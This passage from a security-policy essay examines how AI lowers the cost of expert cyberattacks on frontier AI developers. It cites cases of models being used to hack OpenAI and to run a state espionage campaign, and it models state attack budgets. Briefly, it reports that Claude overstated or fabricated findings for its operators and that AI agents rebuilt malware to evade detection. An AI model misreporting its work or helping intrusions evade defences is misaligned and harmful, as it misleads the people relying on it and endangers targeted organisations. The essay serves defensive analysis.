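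Developers today therefore commit to stopping attackers up to about OC3. A leading state can spend ten times as much as an OC3 attacker on a routine operation against a developer, and a thousand times as much if the developer is a top priority. Anthropic publicly acknowledges part of this gap.

The EU Code may discourage developers from admitting that they expect sophisticated state attacks. A signatory that admits this has to include the state in its security goal and work to stop it, but Anthropic says no developer can yet stop such an attack. The easiest way to comply is therefore to be vague about which attackers one expects.

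## Does the distinction hold when AI makes expert attacks cheaper?

Developers may promise to stop a crime syndicate (OC3), but a syndicate's capability depends on its tools, which have improved a great deal since RAND defined OC3 in 2024.

In September 2026, three security researchers in India from a small firm called Hacktron disclosed that they had used Anthropic's Claude model to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. The researchers combined a flaw in outside software that OpenAI used with a flaw in OpenAI's own login system (Bradbury, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, 2026). They went from studying the first flaw to reaching an internal store of OpenAI's code in less than 72 hours. According to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach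 OpenAI Systems* (2026), they spent under $3,000 on AI.

That is well within RAND's $10,000 ceiling for a single professional (OC2), although it leaves out the researchers' pay and the few months since they started looking for flaws at AI companies. They avoided sensitive information and reported what they found. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours later and paid them $6,500. They reached code, not model weights, and to steal the weights a thief would also have had to get a very large file out unnoticed. Still, few people in 2024 would have expected so little effort to get that far.

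### What happens to people, months and dollars

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, helped the researchers find the flaw in the outside software, but they couldn't build a reliable attack with it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they had a working attack overnight. The team's size and budget had hardly changed, so the improvement would not have shown up in RAND's units.

As AI does more of the skilled work, the same intrusion takes a smaller team, so attackers in a lower category of RAND's table can carry it out. An unchanged system that could stop a crime syndicate in 2024 might therefore fail to stop one in 2026. RAND's list of measures for reaching SL3 would then be out of date, even though the definition of SL3 would be the same.

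An attacker's budget has also become a poorer measure of capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, so the keys' owners paid for the computing.

When AI makes expert attacks easier, it helps small groups and leading states in different ways. A small group could always want a developer's weights more than anything else, but it lacked the capability to get them. AI gives it abilities that only states used to have. A leading state already had the experts, but they could work on only so many targets at once, so it had to set priorities. AI lets it give more targets the attention it once reserved for a few.

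### How good are the models?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an AI research group, combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Most measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

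One of the tests requires a model to complete a whole simulated operation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 17% of attempts, and Mythos 5 succeeded in 37%. The review dates from June, the month Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview, so it doesn't cover Opus 5 or anything later.

A week before the review, Chris Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that the new models did not represent an unexpected jump. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. The written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), cites a forecast that models would score 87% on a test of general software engineering by early 2026. The leading models started the year at around 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can be roughly on trend in ordinary programming and ahead of it in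 hacking. Whether the jump was expected also matters little to a developer whose secure data centre would take two and a half years to build, because the models will have improved several times before it opens.

It is less clear how far the scores apply to well-defended targets, which top-priority operations largely exist to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But according to Quinn of the news site DIGIT, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

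### Small groups with a state's reach

Anthropic's September report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic argues that the supply of working attacks and of people skilled enough to use them once limited cyber operations, and that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals.

| Attacker | Targets | What the attacker got |
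|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Data from several of them, and more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Lone French-speaking political hacker | European parties, media and think tanks, and their software suppliers | Control of at least four websites and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform |
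| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Not the unreleased Claude model that was the goal |

It would be hard to identify the state attacker from these results alone. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, which seems right.

"Collapsed" is too strong, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and the number of organisations attacked measures how widely an attacker spread its effort, not how deeply it got into any one of them. The Russian case stands out more for depth. Anthropic connects the group with Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SolarWinds attackers. The group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also spent several days analysing a stolen drone vision system to learn about its design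 and suppliers. A state had presumably told the group what to go after.

The Chinese-speaking group also prioritised some targets over others. It used its AI against organisations around the world, but according to Anthropic, the operators concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China.

The criminal who attacked the AI companies had made one model a top priority and tried more than a dozen ways to reach it. AI let the criminal attack a new company about every three hours, but the criminal still failed to reach that model. This is somewhat reassuring for Anthropic, but it is only one case, and Anthropic itself reported it.

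Skill still matters too. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they organise AI agents rather than in technical skill. The need to organise agents may not hold small groups back for long, because anyone can download software that does much of it.

### One team, thirty targets

The clearest evidence about states is a Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one attempt in six if that means five.

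Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets. They also approved each move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

If people do only 10–20% of the work on each target, the same staff can handle five to ten times as many targets. The true gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check everything. Claude may also have done some work that no human team would have bothered to do.

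The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available tools, so this was not a top-priority operation in RAND's sense. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* says that many Chinese state-linked groups work like businesses, attacking widely and selling what they steal, and that automation suits them for the same reason it suits other businesses. It also reports that some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was. But the contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 or more for an inbox when people did most of the work, so if AI cuts the labour by even half, many more inboxes become worth stealing.

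The operators still had to decide which 30 organisations to attack, and they had help from people outside the campaign. Anthropic found signs that the operators passed lasting access to other teams once they had collected what they wanted. A state could use AI in this way to break into hundreds of organisations and then assign its scarce experts to the few that turn out to matter.

Anthropic could see this campaign only because the attackers used its model through its own service. A state with its own copy of an equally good model could carry out attacks without any AI company observing it or shutting off its access. This gives states another reason to want a frontier developer's weights, so improvements in a model's hacking ability can make its developer a higher-priority target.

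### When skilled attackers are no longer scarce

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, argues in *Offense at Scale* that most organisations have unknowingly relied on a shortage of expert attackers, which it calls *attacker scarcity*. Sophisticated attacks need these experts, who have time for only a few targets. A 50-person software company faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have better targets, not because its security is good.

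The argument doesn't depend on AI carrying out whole attacks alone. A few steps in an attack, such as turning a flaw into a working tool, hold up the rest because they need a specialist. If AI speeds up those steps, each attack costs less and more targets become worth attacking. That could overwhelm organisations that expect few serious attempts and rely on periodic security reviews and analysts who read each alert.

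Defenders can use the same models, but Irregular thinks they gain less because they have to protect every point, while an attacker can concentrate on the weakest one. The break-in at OpenAI fits this description, since it began with a flaw in third-party software for a community forum.

The evidence on defenders is more encouraging. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. One participant, the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

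Some of the increase may reflect spending rather than a better model, since Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme. A state could also afford a search on that scale, which would cost as much as ten routine operations. But when a defender fixes a flaw, every attacker who had been saving it for later can no longer use it.

Several AI tools had scanned the software library curl before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. It may not have been, or curl may have had few flaws left to find. If few were left, defenders can find and fix most of the flaws that current AI can discover, at least in small, heavily examined software projects.

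The earlier allocation model, with its parts maker, shipping company and prized target, shows which results depend on who adopts these tools. Suppose AI makes each unit of the state's effort ten times as productive. The table gives each target's chance of loss.

| Case | Parts maker | Shipping company | Prized target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0% | 54% | 90% |
| State ten times as productive, defences unchanged | 87% | 94% | 99% |
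| All three defences ten times as strong as well | 0% | 54% | 90% |
| Every defence improves except the parts maker's | 67% | 54% | 90% |

If nobody improves their defences, the risk rises most for the parts maker, which the state used to ignore. If everyone keeps pace with the attackers, nothing changes. In the last case, the parts maker becomes a more likely victim than the shipping company, although it is worth only a fifth as much to the state. Meserole expects something like this for small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which have weak defences but may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past.

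Irregular's argument is therefore strongest for organisations that can't or won't adopt new defences. A frontier developer should be able to keep up better than most, because it can use its best models on its own systems before anyone outside has them. Its smaller suppliers may not keep up, and they offer an attacker another way in.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported in September that reports of flaws had reached record levels but nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced intrusions can stay hidden for a long time. Governments evidently expect worse. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that AI was "drastically lowering the technical barriers and costs" of cyberattacks. Chen blamed American models and didn't mention China's own operations.

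### Which parts of a top-priority operation get cheaper?

A top-priority operation also includes people who never touch a keyboard, and AI has done much less for them.

| Part of the operation | Effect of AI on its cost | What still costs money or time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Large reduction | Checking which flaws are real and useful |
| Writing and repairing tools | Large reduction | Testing against the target's actual equipment |
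| Sorting stolen data | Large reduction | Catching the AI's mistakes and deciding what to do with the results |
| Recruiting insiders | Some reduction in the cost of choosing whom to approach | Winning someone's trust and keeping the contact secret |
| Physical entry | Little | Sending someone to the building |
| Tampering with suppliers | Large reduction for software, little for hardware | Getting hold of equipment before delivery |
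| Access built up over decades | New footholds cost less to create | The years that old ones took |
| Political risk | Unclear, and possibly an increase | Other governments' tolerance |

Attackers used to have to write new malware each time a security product began to detect the old version. The Russia-linked group used AI agents that noticed when this happened and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders.

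AI also eases a state programme's shortage of language skills. An agency with few Korean speakers can use a model to summarise an engineer's stolen messages and find evidence that the engineer is in debt. But an officer still has to meet the engineer and make an offer that could put both of them in prison. A good officer can manage only a limited number of these relationships, and a model that writes code faster does not raise that limit.

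If RAND's scores for human methods are roughly right, AI helps least with the methods that most distinguish the largest operations from smaller ones. AI also does little to help an attacker move a terabyte of weights through a connection whose hardware limits how much data can leave, unless it finds a flaw in that hardware.

AI could raise or lower the political risk a state takes when it attacks. If criminals can now run campaigns that look like a state's, a state can more easily pass for a criminal group. But a state that attacks many more organisations also gives investigators more chances to catch it, and other governments may stop tolerating its attacks.

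### A billion-dollar operation at a discount

AI reduces an operation's total cost more when digital work makes up a larger share of it. Suppose a top-priority operation costs $1 billion and AI cuts the cost of its digital work by a factor of ten. If digital work is half the original cost, it falls from $500 million to $50 million, the rest still costs $500 million, and the total is $550 million. If digital work is 90% of the original cost, it falls from $900 million to $90 million, the rest still costs $100 million, and the total is $190 million.

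In general, if *s* is the digital share and AI divides its cost by *k*, the new total is

$1 billion × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Once *k* is large, further improvements in AI hardly change the total, because most of the remaining cost comes from the parts that AI doesn't make cheaper. Cutting the digital cost by a factor of 100 instead of ten would lower the totals only to $505 million and $109 million.

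| Digital share | Cost after a tenfold cut | Cost after a hundredfold cut | Operations that $5 billion buys after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $550 million | $505 million | 9 |
| 90% | $190 million | $109 million | 26 |

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much of an operation's cost goes to work that AI could do, and the share must vary a great deal. Programming was probably a tiny part of Stuxnet's reported cost, so AI might have saved little. The SolarWinds campaign seems to have been almost entirely digital. If Microsoft's estimate that a thousand engineers worked on it was right, a similar campaign could now cost far less.

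The same budget previously paid for five operations, so on these figures a "handful" could become nine or even 26. But that assumes money is the only limit. If the state has enough experienced recruiters and physical teams for only five full operations, it will still mount only five, even though it could afford more.

It could spend that money on the digital part alone. With a 50% digital share, five full operations now cost $2.75 billion, which leaves $2.25 billion. That is enough to run the digital part of a top-priority operation against 45 more targets at $50 million each. With a 90% share, five full operations cost $950 million, and the remaining $4.05 billion also covers 45 more targets, at $90 million each. Many of these attacks would fail without an insider, and the state may not want to risk being caught so often. But a company that ranks thirtieth on the state's list, and once drew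 only a routine operation, could now face the same hacking tools as the company that ranks first.

Being a low-priority target therefore gives a developer less and less protection from expert hacking, although attackers still largely reserve planted engineers and tampered equipment for high-priority targets. A developer that has relied on being a low priority should worry about its software security before its physical security.

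AI also shortens the warning a developer gets. In the earlier timetable, the state needed 18 months to prepare, so the developer that waited until July 2029 to build was exposed to a serious attempt for 12 months. If AI cuts the digital preparation to two months, expert hacking could begin in September 2029, which is 28 months before the protection is ready, even if the recruited insider still takes until 2031.
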